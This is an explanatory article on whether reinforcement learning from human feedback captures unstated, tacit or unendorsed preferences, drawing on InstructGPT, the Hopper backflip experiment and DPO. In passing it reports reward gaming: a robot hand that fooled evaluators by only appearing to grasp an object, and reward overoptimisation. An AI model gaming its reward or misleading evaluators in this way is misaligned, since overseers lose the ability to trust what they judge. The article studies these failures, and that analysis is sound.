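# Does learning from human feedback capture implicit preferences?

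## How is a model trained on human preferences, and what makes a preference implicit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of the models' output. Evaluators, who may be paid labelers or ordinary users, compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and from about 2019 they applied it to text.

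One argument for RLHF is that people's choices reflect wishes that nobody wrote into the instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contains the best-known statement of this argument. Its goal was a model that acts on a user's explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and on implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful text. Whether comparisons can achieve this depends partly on what "implicit" means and partly on how training uses each choice.

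### One request, several wishes

Suppose someone pastes in the leaflet that came with a blood-pressure tablet and types "Summarise this for my father." The sender has explicitly asked only for a shorter text, but also wants it to give the right dose, keep the warning about taking ibuprofen at the same time, use words that an eighty-year-old without medical training can follow, and skip the inactive ingredients. A summary could satisfy the explicit request and still fail on all of these points.

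An implicit preference affects what a person wants or chooses but is not stated in the instruction. The term covers three different situations, and much of the disagreement about RLHF comes from treating them as the same.

A preference is unstated when the person could put it into words but did not. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a medicine leaflet may not say that every dose in the summary must come from the leaflet, but would say so immediately if asked. People leave such preferences out of a request because any competent human helper would assume them.

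A preference is tacit when a person can apply it to examples but cannot fully put it into words. The sender may see at a glance that one summary gives the right amount of warning about side effects and that another would frighten the old man out of taking his tablets, yet be unable to write a rule for how much warning is too much. Length is similar. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and treated the target length as implicitly part of the task, since the right length depends on how one trades brevity against coverage. The models learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones fell by about 5%. The choices alone do not show whether people favoured longer summaries because they soundly judged the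 coverage to be better or just because they liked longer text.

The second possibility would make it an unendorsed preference, which shapes a person's choices but which the person would reject on reflection. Offered two summaries of the leaflet, the sender may pick the one that calls the tablets "very safe" and barely mentions the risk of fainting, because it is more pleasant to read. The sender would have picked the other summary if they had known what this one left out. A person's considered preference is what they would choose with the relevant information and time to think, and an unendorsed preference departs from it.

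The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A tacit preference stops being tacit once someone finds the words for it. A preference can also be both tacit and unendorsed, because it counts as unendorsed if the person wouldn't stand by it, whether or not they can describe it (the sender may never notice that the soothing tone tipped the choice). The training data records every kind in the same way, as summary A beating summary B. People who argue that comparisons capture implicit preferences usually mean the unstated and tacit kinds, but the procedure also collects the unendorsed kind.

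Ouyang and colleagues' own examples are mostly preferences that users leave unstated in their prompts. OpenAI had written many of these, including truthfulness, into its instructions for labelers. The guidance for the final evaluations asked for clear language, no rambling, an answer to the question the user meant to ask even if they mis-asked it, and summaries with no details that weren't in the source.

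Other researchers use "implicit" in different senses. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what developers align models to, uses it for generic preferences that show in behaviour, such as a liking for well-organised answers, as opposed to values that someone has set out as principles. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), it describes how a user expresses a preference, for example through a rhetorical question, a metaphor, or experiences that come out over several conversations. A sender who remarks that the father needed a dictionary for the last leaflet has implicitly expressed a preference in this second sense, though the sender could also state it outright.

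Implicit feedback, which is different from an implicit preference, is behaviour from which a developer infers a rating that the person did not give. Search engines have long learned from clicks in this way. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched chat logs for users who rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, corrected it or asked for something missing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies learning from the changes that people make to a model's draft before they use it. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. The feedback is implicit, but the preference is explicit because the user's message states it. A labeler who clicks on the better of two leaflet summaries gives explicit feedback that may rest on a preference no one has stated.

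### From demonstrations to comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. That training doesn't specifically teach it to answer questions well. InstructGPT's developers started with such a model, GPT-3, and trained it to imitate good answers that labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model for the later stages.

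Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that the training loss used in imitation does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. A summary that gives the wrong dose and a summary that says "pill" where the labeler wrote "tablet" both depart from the demonstration, but the loss does not account for the wrong dose being more dangerous.

The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator compares their quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, labelers chose the best of four answers, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

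Such a comparison records little information. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be good; it only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, all of which may be wrong. Some interfaces let evaluators mark how much better an answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training the reward model. A summary that loses because it omits the overdose warning then gets the same label as one that loses because of a clumsy sentence.

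The InstructGPT labelers had not written most of the prompts. Their job was to infer what the user meant and to skip requests that were too unclear, so a user's unstated wish reached the data only if a labeler guessed it. Some chat products now also show users two answers to choose between, and developers use AI systems as judges too. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models.

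### From choices to a reward

The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer puts out a single number for a given prompt and answer. This number is the reward. To fit it to people's choices, developers need an assumption about how choices arise from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rate sports teams from their match results:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

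Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and exp is the exponential function. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two rewards is therefore the log odds that an evaluator prefers A to B.

Training runs this backwards, from choices to rewards. For each comparison, the loss is

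loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the developers adjust the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is low when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice that the evaluator actually made.

Suppose the reward model gives the careful summary of the leaflet a reward of 2 and the soothing one a reward of 1. The formula predicts that an evaluator will choose the careful summary 73% of the time. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the evaluator chooses the careful summary, and 1.31 if they choose the soothing one. In the second case, the next adjustment narrows the gap between the rewards. Over many judgements of the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted percentage matches the actual split, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73-to-27 split. The strength of evaluators' feelings affects the gap only to the extent that it makes their choices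 more consistent.

If 10 is added to both rewards, the careful summary has 12 and the soothing one has 11. The difference is still 1, so the prediction and the loss don't change. The absolute level of a reward is therefore meaningless, and a score of 12 is no evidence that a summary is fit to give to a patient. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by convention, shifting all rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The shift can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any comparison between answers to the same prompt. This does no harm to the next stage of training, which also depends only on reward differences within a prompt.

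### From a reward to a new model

Human evaluators take no part in the final stage. The InstructGPT developers used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changed the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. They ran 256,000 of these rounds, roughly eight answers per prompt. The evaluators' preferences, stated or unstated, could affect this stage only through the reward model's scores.

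Those numbers are a fit to a limited sample of text, and a model that trains against them without restraint can drift towards odd outputs that score highly and are no good. This is overoptimisation: the reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. The full objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

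where x is the prompt and y an answer. The policy, π, is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer, and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers that π writes, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would seldom have given. The penalty weight β sets the price. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the charge: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned. In InstructGPT the weight was 0.02, and the main models had a further term in the objective to preserve their skill at predicting ordinary text.

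Without that further term, the objective has an exact ideal solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for an answer by the exponential of the ratio of the answer's reward to the penalty weight. The factor Z(x) then rescales the results so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

Suppose the starting model can write only two summaries of the leaflet. It writes the soothing one 80% of the time and the careful one 20%, and their rewards are 1 and 2, as before. The careful summary's share rises to 40% when the penalty weight β is 1, to 65% when β is 0.5, and to above 99.9% when β is 0.1. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, a very large penalty weight leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer that the starting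 model could produce.

An answer that has zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability after training, however much people would have liked it. Real language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, but an answer that never comes up during training can't be rewarded. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as the evidence that revises it. The same objective is used to train models on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward comes from a test of correctness. The formula doesn't require r to be a human preference, let alone one that the human would endorse.

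The exponential also magnifies small preferences. Suppose two summaries are equally good and equally likely at the start, but evaluators choose the one with the soothing tone 52.5% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a reward gap of only 0.1. At a penalty weight of 0.02, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the soothing summary by exp(5), or about 148. Algorithms such as PPO only approximate the ideal solution, so this figure is not a forecast for an actual model, but it shows why training can strengthen a faint, unendorsed preference in the comparisons.

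### The "implicit reward" of DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then substituted this into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels out. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore train the language model on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

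The quantity that takes the reward's place is

β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. With β at 0.1, a summary that the trained model is twice as likely to write as the starting model was has an implicit reward of about 0.07. "Implicit" here means only that no separate network computes the number, since anyone with both models can work it out from their probabilities. It has no bearing on whether a person left a preference unsaid. If every labeler had followed a written checklist to the letter, so that each preference in the data was fully explicit, DPO would still produce an implicit reward.

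## Why might comparisons capture what people do not or cannot say?

The idea that comparisons can convey more than instructions comes from research on simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train machines on tasks whose goals are complex, poorly defined or hard to specify. Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg.

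### The backflip

Hopper began by moving at random. Periodically, an evaluator saw two clips of its movements, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's reward was the sum of the rewards for its individual moments. Reinforcement learning then trained Hopper to earn more of this reward, and the next clips came from its new attempts. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, to make good use of the evaluator's time.

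After 900 comparisons, which took the evaluator less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Hopper needed about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), but the simulation ran much faster than real time.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand. Their formula was

reward = roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × power + 0.05 × drift)

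where roll is the speed of backward rotation, height is how far the robot's body is off the ground, power is how hard the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already moving, and drift is the speed of backward travel. Hopper learned to flip with this reward too, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for elegance, or even for landing upright. An evaluator watching the clips could favour both without having to define either.

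The comparison between the two flips is informal. The people who developed the method both gave the feedback and judged which flip was more elegant, and someone who spent a week on the formula might have produced a better flip. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that a non-expert's feedback could teach a robot to do backflips, but Christiano and colleagues reported giving the backflip feedback themselves. The amount of feedback also matters. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), the same method received 350 annotations and managed one backflip in eight seconds, when the goal was to do as many as possible.

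Christiano and colleagues used outside contractors for most of their other tests. The tests were standard robot tasks and Atari games that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the learner. The contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the method never got past the first level.

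In these tests the contractors were passing on a goal that someone had already written down, so a good result shows that comparisons can transmit a goal, but not that they can reveal an unwritten one. On a task with Ant, a four-legged robot, human choices even worked better than choices computed from the true score, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. That is an explicit preference. The racing game Enduro better shows what comparisons can add. A learner that plays at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it has little chance to learn what earns points. The evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the learner trained on their choices beat one trained on the game's own score.

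### Recognising a good result

To write a reward function, a person has to list everything that matters, express each item in quantities the machine can measure, and decide how to trade them off against each other. They also have to foresee what the machine might do to score well. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans a table, where a simple reward that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores highly but leaves the person dissatisfied.

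An evaluator who compares two attempts can skip all of this and only has to judge the two cases the machine supplies. If the robot finds a strange way to collect reward, that behaviour turns up in a later pair of clips, and the evaluator can vote against it.

Demonstration is another way to convey a goal without writing it down, but it requires the person to be able to do the task. People can't use their own bodies to show Hopper how to flip, because Hopper moves on a single motorised leg. With text, the limit is skill. Someone who wants a medicine leaflet summarised for their father could write a summary, but perhaps not a very good one, and imitating it would not train a model to do better. The same person may still be able to tell which of two summaries their father would follow more easily.

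Evaluators could instead score each attempt out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A score depends on the evaluator's scale, which can shift over an afternoon, whereas a comparison needs no scale.

These arguments for comparisons are strongest for tacit preferences, because people who can't put a preference into words can offer little besides their reactions. For unstated preferences, comparisons are convenient and remind people of what they want. The sender could have asked for the summary to keep the warning about ibuprofen, but may only think of it after seeing a summary that leaves it out.

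### From robots to assistants

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general proposal for making AI systems act on their users' intentions. They proposed learning a reward from the user's feedback and training the system on that reward, because a user often "only has an implicit understanding of the task objective". The user judges outcomes, and the learning algorithm works out which actions led to them.

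The proposal depends on two assumptions that Leike and colleagues stated, one of which is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. People infer each other's intentions all the time, and machine learning has succeeded with other concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They added that some intentions may have no precise definition, in which case learning from examples would be the only option.

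The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues supported this with an analogy from computer science. For example, the time known algorithms need to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can grow exponentially with the number of towns, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have this asymmetry (the conjecture that P does not equal NP). The analogy is limited because checking a round trip is mechanical and complete, while a person reading a summary can miss things.

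Leike and colleagues also made an exception for yes-or-no questions, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, because judging the answer is as hard as giving it. They argued that judging becomes the easier task again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed recursive reward modelling for outcomes that a person can't judge unaided. Systems trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones. For example, reading a whole novel to rate it is slow, so one assistant could summarise the plot while others check the grammar or describe how the characters develop. The evaluation would have to cover every aspect of quality, because the system being trained might change a neglected aspect in any direction.

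Leike and colleagues also gave a short proof that a suitable reward exists. If there are any possible histories in which the system behaves as intended, a reward given only for those histories will make intended behaviour the best strategy. They acknowledged that the proof doesn't show whether a reward model could represent such a reward or learn it from a practical amount of feedback.

One of their suggestions, especially relevant to language models, is that a system might need far less feedback if it has already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because the feedback then only has to point to those concepts. A language model has read many explanations, warnings and complaints before anyone compares its answers. If it can already tell a careful summary from a careless one, a modest number of choices could be enough to show which kind people want.

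The move to language also removed the true score that the robot experiments had relied on. Christiano and colleagues could compare their robots with this hidden score, but nobody has one for a medicine summary. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, pointed out that RLHF takes its optimisation methods from control theory, where engineers usually have a clear measure of success, such as using the least energy.

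Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to serve both "explicit intentions" and "implicit intentions such as staying truthful", and they cited Leike and colleagues for this aim. But the two papers used "implicit" differently. Leike and colleagues meant a goal that the user grasps but can't fully specify, which is a tacit preference, whereas the preference for truthfulness is mostly an unstated one. The argument for RLHF therefore came to cover both kinds of preference, although the backflip had illustrated only the tacit kind. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but Ouyang and colleagues described the model as aligned to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

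### Leaving the words undefined

The AI company Anthropic relied more openly on evaluators' intuitions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant and largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

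The crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one dataset of about 118,000 comparisons, they asked for help with tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In another of about 44,000, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The instructions weren't entirely open, since Anthropic told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". It selected workers mainly for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and didn't screen them for agreement with its own judgements.

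On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers made the same choice only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. But the largest reward model, which had learned from the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Perhaps fitting one model to many choices averages out individual mistakes and keeps what the evaluators have in common. If so, a reward model could capture a shared intuition better than a typical evaluator's own choices do. The sample was small, though, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unrepresentative.

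They also tried the reward models on an earlier set of paired answers that tested for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models scored the better answer higher 86% of the time, while another research group had reported that people averaged 75%. This is good evidence that loosely instructed people can pass on much of what the researchers had in mind. The models' three confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst case, the reward model scored a polished but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections far above a reply that admitted to not knowing.

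Comparisons about one quality can miss people's preferences about another. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and those trained mainly on harmlessness failed in the same way on helpfulness. This makes sense because the more helpful answer to a question about robbing a bank is usually the more harmful one. The crowdworkers presumably had views about bank robbery, but their choices between helpful replies to ordinary requests gave a reward model little sign of those views. Training on both datasets together largely solved the problem. Anthropic therefore needed to ask the crowdworkers about harm, though it didn't need to define it for them.

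### Choices as evidence of wants

What people do is evidence of what they want, and comparisons are one case of this. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating many kinds of behaviour as choices that reveal a reward, often made without meaning to inform anybody. Someone who pushes a robot away or switches it off has chosen that over letting it carry on. Surroundings can also provide evidence. A pillbox with the days of the week in large print suggests that whoever set it up wanted the doses to be hard to confuse, even if they never said so. On this view, the main difference between a labeler's click and a push is that the labeler knows someone will learn from the click.

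In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a crowd's comparisons can reveal a concern for safety that its members share. This is possible even when the members want different things and nobody labels any outcome as unsafe.

The proof considers sequences of L actions. Each person assigns each action a personal reward between −M and M, and everyone subtracts the same penalty K for an unsafe action. A safe sequence is therefore worth at least −LM to anyone, and an unsafe one is worth at most LM − K. If K is greater than 2LM, every safe sequence is worth more than every unsafe one to every person. For ten actions with personal rewards between −1 and 1, any penalty above 20 is enough. A single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from the whole crowd will then rank all the safe sequences above all the unsafe ones.

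The condition is strict, because it means no one would accept an unsafe action, whatever benefit the task could offer. The proof also assumes that the comparisons reflect people's real rewards, including the penalty. But the proof shows how a preference that nobody states could emerge from many choices made for other reasons.

### What the argument assumes

The general argument is that people can recognise a good answer, so their choices reflect preferences they haven't stated. A reward fitted to those choices will reflect the same preferences, and a model trained on that reward will act on them. This argument holds only if six things are true.

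1. People's choices reflect what they would endorse. This assumption is about unendorsed preferences, such as the sender's liking for the soothing summary, which a reward model would learn along with the rest. Tacit preferences are at risk too, since people find it hard to examine a leaning that they can't describe.

2. Evaluators can see what matters. The sender certainly wants the right dose, but can only choose on that basis if they notice that a summary has it wrong. The assumption is therefore most important for unstated preferences about facts and consequences, and less so for a tacit preference about tone, which is there on the page. The early researchers knew of the problem. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for straining the motors from their robot tasks because evaluators couldn't see the strain in a video, and OpenAI reported a robot hand that fooled evaluators by only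 appearing to grasp an object.

3. A learner can recover the preference from the choices. The sender might pick a summary for being clear or for being short, and the click is the same. This affects every kind of implicit preference, but tacit ones most, because there is no statement to check the learned reward against. Leike and colleagues were optimistic in principle: with unlimited data of the right sort and a large enough model, they expected the correct reward to be learnable.

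4. One reward can stand for many people. Nearly everyone wants the correct dose, so this unstated preference should survive pooling. People differ more in their tacit sense of how blunt a warning ought to be. Leike and colleagues explicitly left aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to combine them. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the company first chose whom to keep working with.

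5. The result carries over to cases that nobody judged. Labelers may have compared summaries of blood-pressure leaflets but never of a chemotherapy protocol. The promise of learning unstated preferences depends heavily on this assumption, since the user is supposed to be spared from repeating them for each new request. Tacit preferences need it as well, and if it fails for them the user can't fall back on writing the preference out.

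6. There was a preference to find. An unstated preference meets this condition by definition, but with a tacit one it is less certain. The sender may have had no view on how much to say about side effects until two summaries appeared side by side, and may then have formed one on the spot. Lambert and colleagues placed the same premise at the head of their own list of the assumptions behind RLHF: "Human preferences and goals exist."

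## What did the InstructGPT experiment show about implicit intentions?

Ouyang and colleagues tested the argument on real requests from OpenAI's customers. They trained three InstructGPT models, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and all three followed instructions much better than GPT-3. The results on implicit intentions were more mixed. When the models became more truthful or less offensive, OpenAI had usually told the labelers in writing that it wanted this.

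### The labelers and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, after a screening test. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political remarks, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own, and the rough pass mark was 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, for which the rough pass mark was an average of 6 out of 7. Finally, they said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

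The test therefore favoured people who already shared the researchers' sense of what was offensive and which answers were good. Anthropic didn't screen its crowdworkers for such agreement, so its results better show what evaluators pass on when left to themselves.

Labelers wrote nearly 90% of the prompts for the demonstrations, because customers didn't often send plain instructions to the original GPT-3. About 80% of the prompts for the rankings, and all of those for reinforcement learning, came from customers. Customers typed their prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. They asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advert, in nearly half of these prompts, and for a summary in only 4%.

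A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of all three InstructGPT models. The researchers had also tried one with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable.

### Following the request

Labelers judged the finished models on prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, 85% of the time.

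GPT-3 was easy to beat because it had only been trained to continue text. In an example from *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the InstructGPT models, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It responded with more requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers put worked examples before each prompt, which made GPT-3 more likely to answer. Two of them had competed to write the best set of examples, as scored by the reward model. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3 when GPT-3 wasn't given the examples.

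InstructGPT also followed limits in the prompt more often, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and missed the task altogether less often. Its extra training used less than 2% of the computing and data used to train GPT-3. OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. This fits Leike and colleagues' suggestion that feedback may only need to point to concepts a system has already learned.

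The 85% reflects more than how well InstructGPT followed explicit instructions. A labeler could also prefer an answer for its accuracy, tone or length, so the researchers needed separate tests for implicit intentions.

### Truthfulness

Only 0.4% of the prompts in the comparison data contained an explicit safety constraint, whereas 26% contained an explicit constraint of another kind. Most customers either left their wishes about safety unstated or didn't have any.

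One test of truthfulness used tasks, such as summarising, in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labelers found invented material in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. This is the paper's clearest gain on an implicit intention, and the one that would matter most to someone summarising a medicine leaflet. But an assistant that invents material in one out of five answers is still not safe for that use.

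The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, without being told to be truthful. Elsewhere, they called the improvement in human ratings "small but significant". They also acknowledged that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning, which two of the benchmark's creators had pointed out. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

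### Toxicity, bias and harm

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of sentences, some rude or violent, and used a classifier to score the continuations. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a response in "a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner". Without that request, InstructGPT had no advantage. Human raters found the same pattern.

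When the prompt asked for offensive language instead, the largest InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following explicit instructions, including harmful ones. On this test, a user who wanted civil text but didn't ask for it would have gained nothing from the training.

The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as gender. In one pair, a mechanic tells a customer that "he", or "she", has finished the repair. The researchers measured how evenly a model divides its probability between the two, using entropy:

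H = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

where p and q are the shares of the two sentences. An even split scores 1, and an 80-to-20 split scores 0.72, whichever sentence the model favours. On the mechanic test, the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 both averaged 0.74. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT fell to 0.70 while GPT-3 rose to 0.80, so by this measure InstructGPT was the more biased of the two. That conclusion is shaky, because a model that confidently avoided stereotypes would also get a low score. The researchers found no clear pattern and claimed no improvement.

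Early in the project, labelers marked answers that were "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer contained violence or denigrated a protected group. According to OpenAI, InstructGPT did not improve significantly on these, and both models gave few such answers. But labelers considered more of InstructGPT's answers suitable for a customer assistant.

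### What OpenAI told the labelers

The preferences for truthful and harmless answers were implicit for the customers, but OpenAI spelled them out for the labelers. In the written guidance for the final evaluations, it defined a harmless answer as one that doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. It also told labelers that an answer shouldn't promote conspiracy theories or assume "football" means the American game, which a customer might never think to mention.

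When these criteria conflicted, the guidance normally put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. Labelers could prefer a more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter, such as medical advice. Labelers who followed this rule would have had to choose the careful summary of the leaflet over one that misleadingly called the tablets "very safe", even if the second was more pleasant to read.

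For borderline cases, OpenAI asked labelers to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. It also told them to use their best judgement when the criteria conflicted. Both instructions left room for tacit judgement, but the researchers also shaped that judgement by answering questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI also mentions direct feedback on particular examples and informal conversations.

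The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can use labelers' choices to train a model to follow a written guideline, even when users never mention it. This is useful because users don't have to repeat the guideline. The experiment is much weaker evidence that comparisons can reveal a preference nobody has written down. The labelers' choices surely reflected some unwritten taste in tone and detail, but the researchers had no way to tell how much of the improvement came from it.

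During training, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explained that the opposite order would have forced them to decide when a model should refuse a request, a question they left for later work. They reversed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

This may explain why InstructGPT improved on some implicit intentions and not on others. A summary with invented details is unhelpful as well as untruthful, so labelers who put helpfulness first would still have had a reason to mark it down. In other cases, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. When the researchers asked how to shoplift without getting caught, GPT-3 only produced more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical tips. The researchers attributed this to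 training data that prioritized helpfulness, and called the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

### Demonstrations, instructions and comparisons

InstructGPT learned from the labelers' own answers as well as from their choices, so its improvements over GPT-3 can't all count as evidence for comparisons. The researchers also tested a model that had learned only from demonstrations. OpenAI published these results for the three kinds of model:

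| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

OpenAI put InstructGPT's rate of invented content at 17% in the announcement and 21% in the paper, and gave no reason for the difference. The toxicity scores in the announcement match the paper's figures for the largest models when they were prompted to be respectful.

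Training on demonstrations alone produced most of the improvement in toxicity and suitability. More surprisingly, InstructGPT invented material about twice as often as the model trained only on demonstrations, which did so in 8% of its answers. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest demonstration-only model 73% of the time.

There are at least two possible reasons for the extra inventions. One is that a model has less room to make things up when it imitates short demonstrations, and half of the demonstrations for labelers' own prompts had no more than 18 tokens (words and word fragments), or about 14 words. The other is that labelers who put helpfulness first were too lenient towards full, confident answers that contained mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

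Comparisons seem to have helped more on TruthfulQA. On the automatic scores, the largest model trained only on demonstrations gave true answers to 52% of the questions, compared with 28% for GPT-3. But only 27% of its answers were both true and informative, hardly more than GPT-3's 25%. It had apparently learned to avoid falsehoods by not saying much. InstructGPT's answers were true 71% of the time and both true and informative 69% of the time. The automatic scores overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, so the real gap may be smaller, but it suggests that comparisons helped the model to be truthful and still answer the question.

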